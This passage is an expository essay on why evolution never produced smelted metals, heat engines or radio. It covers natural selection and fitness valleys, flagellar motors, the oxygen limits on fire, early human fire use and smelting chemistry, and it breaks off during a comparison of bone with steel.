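# Technologies that evolution never produced: smelted metals, heat engines and radio

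## What it means for a technology to have no biological counterpart

Humans smelt metal out of rock, run engines on heat and send messages by radio. Biologists know of no other organism that does any of these things, although life has existed for almost four billion years. In *Nature's Swell, But Is It Worth Copying?*, the biologist Steven Vogel (2003) lists devices that serve people well but "never (or hardly ever)" turn up in living things. His list includes the wheel and axle (at any size visible to the naked eye), metallic materials, woven cloth, long thread spun from short fibres, lighter-than-air craft, and thermal engines, which turn heat into mechanical work.

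The absence of Vogel's entries from nature is more puzzling than the absence of staplers, because so many other human inventions had a living precedent. Live Science's *Why Don't Any Animals Have Wheels?* mentions the magnetic compasses of migrating geese, the sonar of dolphins, beaver dams and the farms of ants, all millions of years older than the human versions. Living things also have some of the ingredients for the missing devices. Vogel notes that every cell has enzymes that handle metal atoms, and metal salts harden many animal parts. The devices work well, too, and thermal engines can far outdo muscle in both efficiency and power for their weight.

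A device that is useful to people may be worth little to an animal. Science Musings' *The nature of the wheel is just not in our nature* reports the biologist Michael LaBarbera's argument that animals are not worse off without wheels. Ship propellers turn about 60 per cent of their power into thrust and aircraft propellers about 80 per cent, while a flapping flexible foil, such as a fish's tail, can reach 96 per cent. On land, a six-inch kerb can stop a wheelchair. A reviewer of Vogel's *Cats' Paws and Catapults* in American Scientist (1998) likewise doubted that animals would be better off with metal parts.

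An absence can therefore have two different causes. The device might do an organism little good, or it might help a great deal but natural selection has no route to it. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of how selection builds things.

### How natural selection builds

Natural selection is the spread of heritable differences that help their bearers leave more offspring. Errors in copying DNA produce these differences. Over many generations, the small changes add up to structures such as eyes and wings.

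*Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (Yudkowsky, 2007) sets out the arithmetic of how a new variant spreads. Suppose its bearers leave 1 + *s* times as many offspring as everyone else. The chance that the variant spreads to the whole population, rather than dying out early through bad luck, is about 2*s*, a result that the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane published in 1927. If it spreads, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations in a population of *N*. An advantage of 3 per cent is large for a single mutation, but in a population of 100,000, a variant with that advantage has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading to everyone, and doing so takes about 768 generations.

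Parts that depend on each other are much less likely to spread. Suppose variant B brings an advantage of 5 per cent, but only in bodies that already carry variant A. While 1 per cent of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05 per cent, and its chance of spreading to the whole population is one in a thousand. In practice A has to become common first, through an advantage of its own, since B is not yet present.

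Biologists say that selection has no foresight, meaning that it does not favour a half-built organ for what it might become. At every intermediate stage, organisms with the partial version have to survive and breed in competition with neighbours that lack it. Useless variants, and even mildly harmful ones, sometimes become common by chance, but a long run of such accidents in the right order is much less likely.

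Directed design means planning towards a goal and preparing parts before they are useful. An engineer can cast a piston months before the cylinder exists, change the designs of both at the same time, and scrap a failed prototype without any organism dying. Yudkowsky gives the example of a programmer who writes a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in a few hours. The programmer can then post the code for strangers to copy, whereas foxes cannot copy a new venom that evolves in snakes.

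Natural selection, unlike a planner, has trouble crossing what biologists call a fitness valley, a series of intermediate stages that bring no advantage, or a disadvantage, before a better form. A family remodeling its kitchen will put up with a month of bad meals because it expects to eat well for years afterward, but a population of animals cannot plan ahead in this way.

One common cause of a valley is a payoff threshold, a size, speed or completeness below which a device gives no benefit. For example, a bridge that reaches nine tenths of the way across a river can't get anyone to the other side. But the threshold only creates a valley if the unfinished parts have no other use, and a partial bridge might already be useful as a fishing pier.

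Serial construction is building in separate steps, often in different places, where each step's product is stored and used in the next. To make bread, for example, a farmer dries the grain, a miller grinds it, the flour sits in a sack for weeks, and a baker puts the dough into an oven hot enough to kill any wheat plant. Animal bodies, by contrast, mostly grow their parts in place, with the parts alive and in use the whole time.

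Organisms also build outside their bodies. An organism's extended phenotype includes the effects its genes have beyond its own body, such as a bird's nest. The *American Scientist* reviewer adds beavers, which trim logs for their dams, and the worms and insect larvae that select sand grains and glue them into houses. A furnace, like a termite mound, would not have to be made of living tissue, so the fact that tissue could not survive inside one does not explain why evolution never produced furnaces.

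### Function, principle or material

Whether a device has a biological counterpart depends on whether the two must do the same job, work by the same physical principle, or consist of the same material. For an electric motor, the answer can change greatly with the criterion.

Many bacteria swim by turning a corkscrew-shaped filament, the flagellum, with a motor at its base. Wolchover (2026), in *What Physical ‘Life Force’ Turns Biology’s Wheels?*, describes how the motor works, including details that biologists settled only in the past few years. The cell constantly pumps out protons, which are hydrogen atoms stripped of their electron, and they flow back in. Some return through small protein complexes called stators, and each proton that passes through turns a ring of five proteins by a tenth of a turn. These rings act as cogs on a much larger ring of 34 proteins, which turns the flagellum.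 The flagellum spins several hundred times a second and can move the cell ten or more times its own length each second.

The bacterial flagellum and its motor are clearly counterparts to a boat's propeller and motor in function, but not in material, since they consist of protein and have no copper or iron windings. Specialists disagree about the motor's physical principle. Wolchover calls it an electric motor. *Electric Field Driven Torque in ATP Synthase* compares the whole family of ion-driven rotary motors to a battery-powered one, because a voltage across the cell's membrane helps to drive them. Yet when Vogel's book seemed to imply that an electrical motor drives the flagellum, the *American Scientist* reviewer included this among a few quibbles with the book. Both views have some merit. Charged particles do run down a voltage and turn a rotor, but part of the push comes from the difference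 in proton concentration between the outside and inside of the cell, and the bacterium has nothing like the magnetic field that produces the turning force in an ordinary electric motor.

Function is too loose a test of whether metals, heat engines and radio have biological counterparts, because living things do similar jobs by other means. Bone and tooth do much of what metal does in a tool, muscle does mechanical work, and birdsong carries a message across a valley. For metals, the test is the material itself. For heat engines, it is the principle of drawing work from heat as it flows from a hot place to a cold one, and for radio, the principle of using a wave that detaches from its source and travels away. Substitutes still help explain why evolution never produced these technologies, since an animal with a good substitute has less to gain from the technology itself.

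### Is technology itself a product of evolution?

A critic may object that evolution did produce radio, if indirectly, because it produced the human brains that build radios. One reader's comment on Yudkowsky's essay argues that anyone who gives a rattlesnake no credit for its rattle should give an engineer no credit for her brain. Another reader replied that he would give her no credit for having the brain, but might give her some for using it well.

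Whether a technology has a biological counterpart depends on which traits selection acted on and what it favoured them for. Among the ancestors of beavers, heritable differences in building behaviour changed how many young survived, so the success of the dams shaped the genes for building them. Blast furnaces have no such history, because selection never favoured genes for reducing iron ore. It gave human ancestors general abilities, including gripping hands, memory, planning, language and learning from others, which people much later used for smelting. Smiths taught each improvement to their apprentices rather than passing it on genetically, so a child who grows up where nobody smelts will not smelt. The *American Scientist* reviewer calls each of the animal builders a "one-trick pony", as one would expect if selection had shaped each for its trick.

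Biologists use the term *exaptation*, from Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba, for an old trait that takes on a new function. *How Did the Archaellum Get Its Rotation?* gives the example of lightweight feathered wings, which existed in early forms before they served for flight. One could call a smith's brain an exaptation for smelting, but the label fits only in part. Once feathered limbs were used for flight, selection reshaped them for flying, whereas the steam engine has not changed human bodies in any comparable way. The distinction is less clear for very old technologies. Toolmaking may be older than *Homo sapiens*, as the same review points out, so tools may have had time to alter the bodies of their users. Radio, at little more than a century old, is too recent to have done so.

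### Haldane's wheel and magnet

A claim that life lacks something rests on what people have found so far, and the well-known biologist Haldane seems to have got one wrong. In 1949 he published a debate with two opponents of evolution, Douglas Dewar and L. M. Davies, in which he reportedly wrote that evolution could never produce certain mechanisms, "such as the wheel and magnet, which would be useless till fairly perfect". In the terms used above, he thought both devices sat behind a payoff threshold.

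The remark needs some care because it circulates mostly in creationist writing. *Creationism and the Wheel*, a discussion that BioBeing (2003) opened on a sceptics' forum, is a more neutral source, but it is second-hand. A contributor copied the words from a 1998 article by the creationist Jonathan Sarfati, who cites page 90 of the debate, then added "assuming the cite is right" and asked whether anyone had the book. Sarfati also says that Haldane would have taken such a machine as proof against evolution, but this is Sarfati's interpretation and goes further than the quoted words.

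If Haldane did write it, he was proved wrong about the wheel within 25 years. In 1973 Howard Berg proposed that the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating its flagella, which biologists had assumed could only wag. According to Wolchover, Berg stuck two cells together by their flagella and saw the cells spin in opposite directions, which wagging would not explain. According to Manson (2022), in *Rotary Nanomotors in the Rear View Mirror*, Paul Boyer suggested in 1987 that ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the molecule cells use to carry energy, is also a rotary device, and biologists now count at least three independent origins of rotating machinery. *A new class of biological ion-driven rotary molecular motors with 5:2 symmetry* dates the first direct observation of the enzyme's rotation to 1997. All known organisms, including humans, use ATP synthase.

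Magnets also turned out to have a biological counterpart. In 1962 Heinz Lowenstam reported magnetite, a magnetic iron oxide, in the teeth of chitons, a kind of marine mollusc, and in 1975 Richard Blakemore described bacteria that line up with magnetic fields. The 1979 Physics Today news item *Magnetite in bacteria linked to orientation* reports that the crystals in such bacteria fall within the narrow range of sizes that makes the best magnets, which an article in Strange Horizons puts at 30 to 100 nanometres. In a much smaller crystal, the jostling of the atoms keeps scrambling the magnetism, so Haldane was right that a threshold exists, but a single cell can grow a crystal large enough to pass it.

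With the wheel, he was wrong to suppose that the parts had no use until the whole was nearly finished. *How Did the Archaellum Get Its Rotation?* explains that biologists think the flagellum got its rotation from a family of ion channels that already turned while doing other work. He also misjudged the effect of scale. A freely turning wheel cannot have blood vessels running into it, because they would twist into knots. A cell doesn't need them, since food and oxygen reach its parts by diffusion. But diffusion time grows with the square of the distance, as a contributor to BioBeing's thread points out, so a wheel ten thousand times wider would take a hundred million times as long to supply. Richard Dawkins, also quoted in the thread, argued in 1996 that this supply problem may be why large animals have no wheels, because they would have to grow them in place, whereas people make wheels separately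 out of dead material and mount them.

Writers can also defend a claim of absence too strongly. The biologist Robin Holliday, whose 2003 article prompted the thread, maintained that there are no wheels anywhere in the animal kingdom and dismissed the flagellum as scarcely wheel-like. Bacteria are not animals, so their flagella do not contradict his claim, but many clams and snails also have a rotating part. This is the crystalline style, a clear rod that reaches from a pouch into the stomach. Tiny beating hairs in the pouch spin the rod, which winds in strings of mucus and releases digestive enzymes as its tip dissolves. Zoologists disagree about how fast it turns and whether it ever stops. The rod does not move the animal along, so wheeled travel is still missing, but it does rotate freely inside a many-celled animal. It needs no blood supply because it is a dead secretion that the animal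 keeps replacing from one end.

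## Controlled fire, the step that smelting and steam engines depend on

The inventors of smelting and the steam engine heated their furnaces and boilers by burning wood, charcoal or coal. Keeping a fire going is much easier than building a furnace or boiler, and people were doing it hundreds of thousands of years before anyone smelted copper. Yet biologists know of no other species that keeps fires going. The fact that such heat kills living things can't alone explain this, because a fire, like a furnace, burns outside the body.

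### What keeps a flame alight

Burning is a reaction between a fuel and an oxidant, usually the oxygen in the air, that gives off heat. Wood can sit in air for years without catching fire because the reaction needs heat to start. A flame lasts only if the burning fuel gives off enough heat to ignite the fuel next to it. Cells also combine food with oxygen, but their enzymes split the reaction into many small steps at body temperature, so nothing gets hot enough to catch fire.

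A very small flame goes out because it loses heat too fast. Gutkowski and Parra-Santos (2014) set out the geometry for a flame moving along a narrow tube in *Quenching Distance and Quenching Diameter Ratio for Flames Propagating In Propane/Air Mixtures*. The flame produces heat throughout its volume but loses it through the surface next to the wall. In a tube of diameter *d*, a flame of thickness *δ* has a surface of π*dδ* and a volume of π*d*²*δ*/4, so the ratio of surface to volume is 4/*d*. Halving the tube's width therefore doubles the surface through which each unit of flame volume loses heat. They also lit propane and air in progressively narrower ducts. The flame travelled at 67.5 centimetres per second in a duct 15 millimetres wide, but at only about 25 in one of 2.5 millimetres, close to the width at which it died.

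Engineers call that critical width the quenching distance. It varies with the mixture and the shape of the gap. *Limits for hydrogen leaks that can support stable flames* (Butler, Moran and colleagues, 2009) gives standard values of 2.3 millimetres for methane, 1.78 for propane and 0.51 for hydrogen, the lowest of any fuel. A typical animal cell is 0.01 to 0.02 millimetres across, so about a hundred cells in a row would span the distance for propane. A fruit fly is about 3 millimetres long, but its body is too narrow to hold a propane flame.

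Flames in the open have a minimum size too. Butler and colleagues lit hydrogen at holes as small as 8 thousandths of a millimetre and turned down the flow until the flame died. The weakest flame gave off 0.46 watts, roughly as much heat as a mouse, and was the weakest recorded at the time. Methane and propane flames needed about ten times as much fuel by mass. For each fuel, the minimum flow depended little on the size of the hole, so a smaller burner does not allow a much smaller flame.

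Fire therefore can't start inside a single cell and grow over many generations. But the minimum size of a flame is only a few millimetres, which does not stop an animal the size of a crow or a beaver from tending a fire on the ground beside it.

### How long the air has supported fire

For most of the history of life, the air held too little oxygen for anything to burn in the open. Balbi and Frank (2023), in *The Oxygen Bottleneck for Technospheres*, put the threshold at about 18 per cent oxygen, compared with 21 per cent today. In experiments with paper, burning stopped at around 16 per cent, and ignition was very unlikely below 18.5 per cent and certain only above 20 per cent. Other experiments suggested that below 18 per cent, materials burn only with the oxygen they already contain.

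Animals can live with less oxygen than fire needs. Balbi and Frank cite estimates that the smallest animals with a circulatory system need 2 per cent oxygen, and animals the size of the smallest mammals about 12 per cent. They conclude that a planet could have intelligent, tool-using animals but too little oxygen for fire, and hence for metalworking as humans developed it. Such animals might get heat from hot springs or focused sunlight, but neither is as portable or as widely available as burning wood.

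On Earth, oxygen rose from less than one part per million to between 0.06 and 2 per cent about 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago. It passed 3 per cent between 750 and 520 million years ago and later reached modern levels. Wildfires needed oxygen and also fuel, which plants supplied once they had spread over the land. *Limitation of atmospheric composition by combustion-explosion in exoplanetary atmospheres* (2018) puts the oxygen peak at 300 to 400 million years ago and mentions fossil charcoal from fires started by lightning.

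Fire has therefore been available for roughly the last 400 million years, about a tenth of the history of life. Balbi and Frank add that burning may have stopped for a few tens of millions of years around 180 to 200 million years ago, although this depends on uncertain reconstructions of the ancient air. The oxygen limit makes the absence of fire-keeping animals less surprising, but 400 million years was still long enough for insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats to each evolve flight separately.

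### Using fire and making it

Humans probably first used wildfires, then learned to carry and maintain fire, and only later learned to light it (Davis, Hatch and colleagues, 2025, *Earliest evidence of making fire*). The oldest traces come from Koobi Fora and Chesowanja in Kenya, 1.6 to 1.4 million years ago, but wildfires are hard to rule out at open-air sites like these. *The discovery of fire by humans* points out that the burnt material at Chesowanja, a few lumps of baked clay, may have come from a natural burn nearby.

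The case is stronger at Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa because wildfires seldom burn inside caves. Ash found there with burnt plants and bone dates to about a million years ago. *Burn Selection* (Cuddihy, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this the earliest undisputed evidence of controlled fire, but Davis and colleagues include the cave among the sites that are difficult to interpret. Fire use seems to have been widespread in Europe, Africa and the Levant by 350,000 to 200,000 years ago.

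A hearth shows that people used fire, but not how they got it, since embers from a lightning strike and sparks from a flint can leave the same ash. For evidence that people made fire, archaeologists look for the tools. One way to make fire is to strike flint against pyrite, an iron sulphide, which throws off sparks. Pyrite often crumbles in humid air, according to *Neandertal fire-making technology inferred from microwear analysis*, so few pieces survive. Until recently the best early evidence was a few dozen Neanderthal handaxes from France, about 50,000 years old, with wear that matched the marks from striking pyrite in experiments.

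In December 2025, Davis and colleagues reported evidence of fire-making more than 400,000 years ago at Barnham, in Suffolk, England. In an old clay pit, they found a patch of reddened silt, about 55 by 30 centimetres, and four heat-shattered handaxes. Several tests suggested that the patch was a hearth. The team heated unburnt silt from the site in a laboratory, and its magnetic properties matched the patch most closely after twelve or more separate four-hour heatings. Repeated burning in one spot is more typical of people than of wildfires. The patch also held a high proportion of the heavier smoke compounds that hearths tend to leave, and some of the sediment had reached more than 750 °C.

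The evidence that these people lit their fires is weaker, and consists mainly of two small pieces of pyrite. Surveys of more than 121,000 stones from the region found no pyrite, so Davis and colleagues conclude that people brought it to the site. But neither piece lay in the reddened patch. One was near heated flint about 45 metres away, and the other was on the surface of the old soil in another part of the pit.

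The archaeologist Dennis Sandgathe told Scientific American that the finds convinced him, but he thinks that people discovered and forgot fire-making many times, because nobody has found pyrite at any of the dozens of other sites from the period. Pyrite decays, which weakens that argument somewhat. The anthropologist Michael Chazan similarly told Zimmer (2025), of the New York Times, that the skill looked local and that other Neanderthals may still have gathered embers from natural fires. Hawks, in *Sparking ancient fires*, stresses that people managed fire at many earlier sites, some at least a million years older than Barnham. If so, people can live with fire for a very long time before learning to light it, and the habit to look for in other animals is tending fire.

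### Animals and plants that live with fire

Many species have adapted to wildfires. Cuddihy and colleagues mention beetles that detect forest fires with heat-sensing pits, and savannah chimpanzees that use natural fires to vary their diet. Some plants need fire to reproduce. Certain pines keep their seeds in cones sealed with resin until a fire melts it, and the seeds of many shrubs sprout only after heat has cracked their coats or smoke has reached them. The seedlings then grow on cleared ground with little competition. Some ecologists think such plants have also evolved to burn more easily. But a plant has to wait for a fire to arrive and cannot keep it going.

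Some birds of prey in northern Australia seem to come closer to handling fire than any other nonhuman animal. *Intentional Fire-Spreading by “Firehawk” Raptors in Northern Australia* (Bonta, Gosford et al., 2017) collects reports of black kites, whistling kites and brown falcons that pick up smouldering sticks and drop them in unburnt grass up to a kilometre away, apparently to drive out prey. Co-author Dick Eussen was fighting a grass fire near a uranium mine when he had to put out seven new fires, all of which he blamed on kites. About 25 birds were hunting there, but only two were good at carrying sticks.

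Almost all the evidence is testimony. Bonta and colleagues drew on seven non-Aboriginal informants and the traditions of twelve Aboriginal groups, some of whom re-enact the behaviour in ceremonies. They asked for photographs and videos but received none they could use, and they knew of no published experiments. The Nature Conservancy's *Australian “Firehawk” Raptors Intentionally Spread Wildfires* (2018) reports that most of the people interviewed had seen the behaviour only once or a few times, despite decades of working around fires.

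Sceptics mostly accept that birds sometimes pick up burning sticks, but they think the birds grab them by accident while snatching at prey. That would explain a kite that drops a hot stick straight away, but it is a poorer explanation for birds that repeatedly carry sticks across a road or a river. Several witnesses describe birds doing this, although most of them had heard of the behaviour before they saw it. In any case, nobody reports a bird feeding a fire or keeping one in place.

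### Why no animal keeps a hearth

Animals can inherit the habit of tending a source of heat outside their bodies. The malleefowl, an Australian bird, buries its eggs in a mound of sand and rotting leaves, which give off heat. The male keeps the eggs at around 33 °C for months by opening and covering the mound. The chicks dig themselves out and get no parental care, so they do not learn the skill from their parents. This raises the question of why selection has never produced a bird that tends a fire.

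Danger seems to be only part of the reason other animals don't control fire. Cuddihy and colleagues report that nearly 11 million people worldwide needed medical attention for burns in 2004, and more than 180,000 died. They argue that burns have been common enough to shape human genes. Of 94 genes that respond to burns in both humans and rats, at least nine (almost 10 per cent) show signs of selection in the human lineage, compared with an estimated 2 to 5 per cent of genes in general. Several genes on their list also help to fight infection, so disease could have produced some of this pattern. Sleeping beside a fire must be dangerous for any animal, especially in a nest of dry grass, but kites already hunt by the hundred at the edge of bushfires, which are far more dangerous than a small hearth.

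A fire also needs a steady supply of fuel. One that burns half a kilogram of wood an hour needs 12 kilograms a day, in wet weather as well as dry. Davis and colleagues note that early humans who relied on wildfire would have had to divert effort from hunting and foraging to carrying and maintaining the fire. Still, some animals are able to gather fuel, since beavers cut and haul wood for their dams.

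Getting fire in the first place is harder, because lightning fires are rare and unpredictable in most places. A habit of tending fire helps only the animals that find a fire. If one in a hundred does, the habit's average advantage, and with it the chance that the habit spreads through the population, is a hundred times smaller than if all did. The habit would be much more likely to spread in savannas that burn almost every year, which is probably why the firehawk reports come from such a place.

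Tending a fire imperfectly may also bring very little benefit. A malleefowl that tends its mound slightly better has slightly warmer eggs, and if the mound cools, the bird can often adjust the covering. But an animal that lets its fire go out has to wait for the next lightning strike. Adding one branch to a smouldering log might still provide another hour of warmth on a cold night, but an animal with good fur and a gut suited to raw food gains less from that hour than a human would. Spreading fire doesn't lead naturally to keeping it either, because a kite benefits from flames that race through fresh grass, while a hearth fire is useful only if it stays in place.

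People have to learn how to keep a fire, but this is a weaker explanation than it first appears, because the malleefowl's skill shows that an inherited habit can respond to changing conditions from day to day. Learning probably mattered more as a way around the other obstacles. Someone who has sat by a neighbour's fire knows how useful it is and will carry wood all afternoon to have one too. A family whose fire goes out can fetch embers from another camp. If Sandgathe is right that people kept forgetting how to make fire, a group that lost the skill could relearn it from its neighbours within a generation, without waiting for a new mutation.

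## Smelted metals

Smelting means heating ore with a substance that removes its oxygen or sulphur and leaves metal. The furnace turns the metal ions in the ore into metal atoms and gathers those atoms into a lump that a smith can shape. Some microbes can also turn ions of certain metals into atoms, but nobody has found an organism that makes a solid metal part.

### How a furnace turns ore into metal

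Malachite, a bright green mineral, is one of the easiest copper ores to smelt. At a few hundred degrees it breaks down into black copper oxide, carbon dioxide and steam. The smelter buries it in burning charcoal, in a pit or a clay vessel, and blows air in through a pipe. Charcoal next to the pipe burns to carbon dioxide. Farther in, where the oxygen has run out, this gas reacts with more hot charcoal to form carbon monoxide:

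CO₂ + C → 2CO

This reaction yields much carbon monoxide only above about 800 °C, according to Radivojević, Rehren and colleagues (2010), in *On the origins of extractive metallurgy*. The carbon monoxide then removes the oxygen from the copper oxide:

CuO + CO → Cu + CO₂

Chemists call this reduction: each copper ion gains two electrons and becomes a metal atom.

At 800 °C the new copper forms fine grains scattered through the rock that came with the ore, so it can't be made into an axe. Above 1084 °C copper melts and the grains run together. The waste rock, the ash and some of the clay also melt, forming a glassy liquid called slag, which separates from the metal. The Barnham hearth was about 300 degrees too cool to melt copper. Smelters reached the necessary temperature by blowing air into the fire.

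Some archaeologists have suggested that the first smelters worked in two steps, reducing the ore in a cool fire and melting the metal later. Radivojević and colleagues doubt it. Reduction is slow in a cool fire, and a blowpipe easily heats the nearest charcoal to 1200 °C, so a smelter would have had trouble keeping the whole vessel cool enough.

Carbon monoxide also reduces iron ore, which is usually an oxide (Fe₂O₃ + 3CO → 2Fe + 3CO₂). Copper oxide loses its oxygen even in gas that is nearly all carbon dioxide, but iron oxide loses the last of its oxygen only when the gas contains two or three times as much carbon monoxide as carbon dioxide. Smelting iron therefore takes more charcoal and closer control of the air.

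Iron melts at 1538 °C, hotter than early furnaces could get. At about 1200 °C the slag melted and ran off, leaving the iron as a spongy lump called a bloom. A smith then reheated the bloom and hammered it to squeeze out the remaining slag and weld the grains together. Blast furnaces came later. In them, the iron absorbs about 4 per cent carbon, which lowers its melting point to around 1150 °C, so it melts and can be poured.

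Smelting is a clear case of serial construction. Charcoal burners heat wood under a cover of earth so that it chars without burning away. Miners dig the ore, potters make the vessels, and people can store all these products for months before lighting the furnace.

### How long metallurgy took

Metallurgy took millennia to develop. Radivojević and colleagues trace the use of green copper minerals for beads and pigments back to the eleventh millennium BC. Near the end of the ninth, people at Çayönü Tepesi in eastern Turkey were working native copper, which occurs naturally as metal, and apparently softened it with heat. None of this required temperatures above a few hundred degrees.

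The earliest secure evidence of smelting comes from Belovode in eastern Serbia and dates to about 5000 BC, some 3,000 years after Çayönü. The finds include ore, slag and a droplet of copper. Remelting old copper also leaves slag, so archaeologists look for slag rich in other metals from the ore, such as iron and manganese. The people of Belovode got the mineral for their beads and the ore for smelting from different sources, which suggests that they knew their materials well. *The Rise of Metallurgy in Eurasia*, which reports on later excavations there, also describes the smelting evidence as secure.

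An older claim comes from Çatal Höyük in Turkey, where researchers in the 1960s reported copper slag from about 6500 BC. Radivojević and colleagues think some of it is burnt metal from melting copper. Other fragments were hot only briefly, and the layer they came from shows signs of a large destructive fire.

The step from smelting to bronze was quicker. Asmus's *Rise of Metallurgy Project finds earliest tin-bronze in Serbia* describes a scrap of bronze from nearby Pločnik that is at least 6,500 years old, so smiths were using a copper-tin alloy within about 500 years of the first known smelting. Iron took much longer. Most early iron objects were made from meteorites, which already contain metallic iron. Archaeologists usually date regular iron smelting to the second millennium BC, and iron became common around the eastern Mediterranean only after about 1200 BC, nearly 7,000 years after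 people at Çayönü first worked copper.

### Which metals a cell can make

Cells constantly reduce substances without a furnace. Whether a cell can reduce a particular metal depends largely on the metal's electrode potential, which measures in volts how readily its ions accept electrons. Electrons flow spontaneously from a substance with a lower potential to one with a higher potential. In cells, the molecule NADH carries electrons taken from food at about −0.32 volts, and a small protein called ferredoxin carries them at about −0.42. The table compares standard textbook potentials with that of NADH. A positive margin means that electrons from NADH can turn the ions into metal.

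| Metal | Standard potential | Margin over NADH | Melting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | +1.50 V | +1.82 V | 1064 °C |
| Silver | +0.80 V | +1.12 V | 962 °C |
| Copper | +0.34 V | +0.66 V | 1084 °C |
| Iron | −0.44 V | −0.12 V | 1538 °C |
| Aluminium | −1.66 V | −1.34 V | 660 °C |

These values assume a very strong solution, with one mole of ions per litre. For copper and iron, whose ions each take two electrons, the potential falls by about 0.03 volts with every tenfold dilution. At 0.05 millimoles per litre, copper's potential drops to +0.21 volts, still well above that of NADH. Iron's drops to −0.57 volts, too low for either NADH or ferredoxin to reduce it.

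Microbes make particles of the metals at the top of the table. The soil bacterium *Cupriavidus metallidurans* turns dissolved gold, which is poisonous to it, into tiny grains of metal. *Biomineralization of Cu2S Nanoparticles by Geobacter sulfurreducens* notes that some bacteria can respire with silver or palladium ions, passing electrons to them as animals pass electrons to oxygen.

The review *Bacterial extracellular electron transfer* describes an experiment at the dilution given above. Researchers kept *Shewanella oneidensis* without oxygen in a copper sulphate solution and fed it lactate. Grains of copper 20 to 50 nanometres across formed inside the cells. A related species left most of its grains on the cell surface. Microbes in waterlogged soils also precipitate metallic copper, according to *Copper bioreduction and nanoparticle synthesis by an enrichment culture*. If other microbes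 there later produce sulphide, the metal turns into copper sulphide.

Vogel's statement that no organism is known to contain a metallic material therefore needs a small exception for these grains. But the grains seem to be waste. Copper ions are toxic in excess, so a bacterium benefits from turning them into metal even if it has no use for the grains.

Iron is a marginal case. *Biogenic metallic elements in the human brain?* (Everett, Lermyte and colleagues, 2021) reported nanometre-sized deposits of metallic iron and copper in protein plaques from people with Alzheimer's disease. The deposits might have formed in the brain, since *On the origin of metal species in the human brain* cites test-tube evidence that the plaque protein can reduce stored iron to metal. The iron might instead have come from polluted air, which *Label-Free In Situ Chemical Characterization of Amyloid Plaques in Human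 Brain Tissues* leaves open, although such small particles should rust before they reach the brain. The amounts are minute, the tissue is diseased, and nobody has found a biological function for the metal.

Photosynthesis comes closer to what making iron requires. Light raises electrons in plants to about −1.2 volts, which is more than enough, but they drop to ferredoxin's level within millionths of a second.

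No chemistry in water can produce aluminium metal. At the acidity of a typical cell, water accepts electrons at about −0.41 volts and releases hydrogen, so any source of electrons strong enough to make aluminium would split the water first. Industry avoids this by passing a current through aluminium oxide dissolved in a molten salt at around 960 °C.

### From grains to a solid part

A furnace joins grains of copper by melting them, which no cell could survive. The deep-sea microbe *Methanopyrus kandleri* holds the record for growth at high temperature, 122 °C. *Living at the Extremes* adds that another microbe survives at 130 °C. *The Adaptability of Life on Earth and the Diversity of Planetary Habitats* points out that DNA falls apart in water above about 150 °C, so future discoveries are unlikely to raise the limit much. Copper melts almost 1,000 degrees above the 122 °C record. The few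 metals that melt below it include mercury, gallium and sodium, none of which could serve as a hard body part such as a tooth.

However, metal can form a solid part without melting. Electroplaters grow solid copper at close to room temperature by running a current through a copper solution. Copper ions gain electrons at the object's surface, and the metal thickens atom by atom. So the 122 °C limit rules out casting, but a living cell could in principle deposit copper this way.

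A typical copper-plating bath contains about 0.8 moles of copper per litre, far more than an organism normally encounters and enough to poison most cells. That is some 16,000 times the concentration in the *Shewanella* experiment. A litre of the *Shewanella* solution holds only about 3 milligrams of copper, so a one-gram tooth would take all the copper from more than 300 litres. The cell would also have to keep adding atoms to a single piece of metal, whereas *Shewanella* makes a powder of many separate grains.

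The metals that cells can most easily make would be poor materials for a tooth or a skeleton. Soft, pure copper bends permanently at less than half the stress that breaks bone, and pure gold and silver are softer still. Iron would be much better, but it is at the limit of what cell chemistry can produce.

### Jaws and teeth that contain metal atoms

Many animals strengthen their hard parts with metal atoms without making metal. Schofield, Bailey and colleagues (*The homogenous alternative to biomineralization*, 2021) measured the hardness of leafcutter ant jaws by pressing a tiny diamond point into them. The hardness was 0.37 gigapascals where the jaw contained no zinc and 0.99 in the zinc-rich teeth, compared with 0.72 for aluminium. The teeth were also nearly twice as stiff as the rest of the jaw.

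A stiffer tooth flattens less as it presses on something, so the force stays on a smaller area. Using a simplified model rather than measured bites, the team calculated that an ant with zinc-rich teeth needs only 62 per cent as much force to pierce another ant's armour as it would with plain teeth. For a leaf, it needs 98 per cent as much, because a leaf is soft enough to give way around any tooth. The benefit to a leafcutter may therefore come mostly from fighting and from cutting things tougher than leaves.

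The zinc is not metallic and seems to sit in the jaw as single atoms attached to protein. *Zinc accumulation in the jaw of Nereis aibuhitensis* (Kato, Kashiwabara and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the zinc in worm jaws is mostly non-crystalline. Single atoms have an advantage over mineral or metal grains because they leave no coarse lumps in the material. An ant's cutting edge can be as fine as 50 nanometres in radius, whereas the mineral pieces in a crab's claw are typically several thousand nanometres across.

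Bloodworm jaws contain copper, but as a salt rather than as metal. The copper is most concentrated towards the tip. Vogel describes work showing that copper-bearing fibres are more concentrated in the middle of the jaw than near the surface. The softer surface makes a crack less likely to start when the worm bites gravel.

Chitons and limpets scrape algae off rocks with teeth that contain iron oxides (magnetite in chitons, goethite in limpets). Schofield and colleagues measured the hardness of chiton teeth with two methods. By one, the teeth were harder than stainless steel, but by the other they were less than half as hard as the steel. Breaking them took less than a tenth of the energy needed to break the zinc-rich materials, though a broken tooth matters little to a chiton because it keeps growing new ones.

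The scaly-foot snail, which lives at hot springs on the floor of the Indian Ocean, has iron sulphide in its shell and in the scales on its foot. The scales look metallic, but the material is a mineral, akin to bone, as the Biology Stack Exchange contributor shigeta correctly says. The magnetite crystals in magnetic bacteria are not metal either, although shigeta counts them as such. Their iron exists as ions in a lattice with oxygen, much as in ore, so a smelter would still have to reduce it to produce metal.

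### Why are bones not made of steel?

In *Why are your bones not made of steel?* (*Materials Today*, 2010), the engineer David Taylor compares bone with steel. Bone breaks at a tensile stress of about 150 megapascals, after stretching by 2 per cent, and its fracture toughness (resistance to a spreading crack) is 4 MPa√m. Taylor writes that alloy steels can be ten times better on all three measures.

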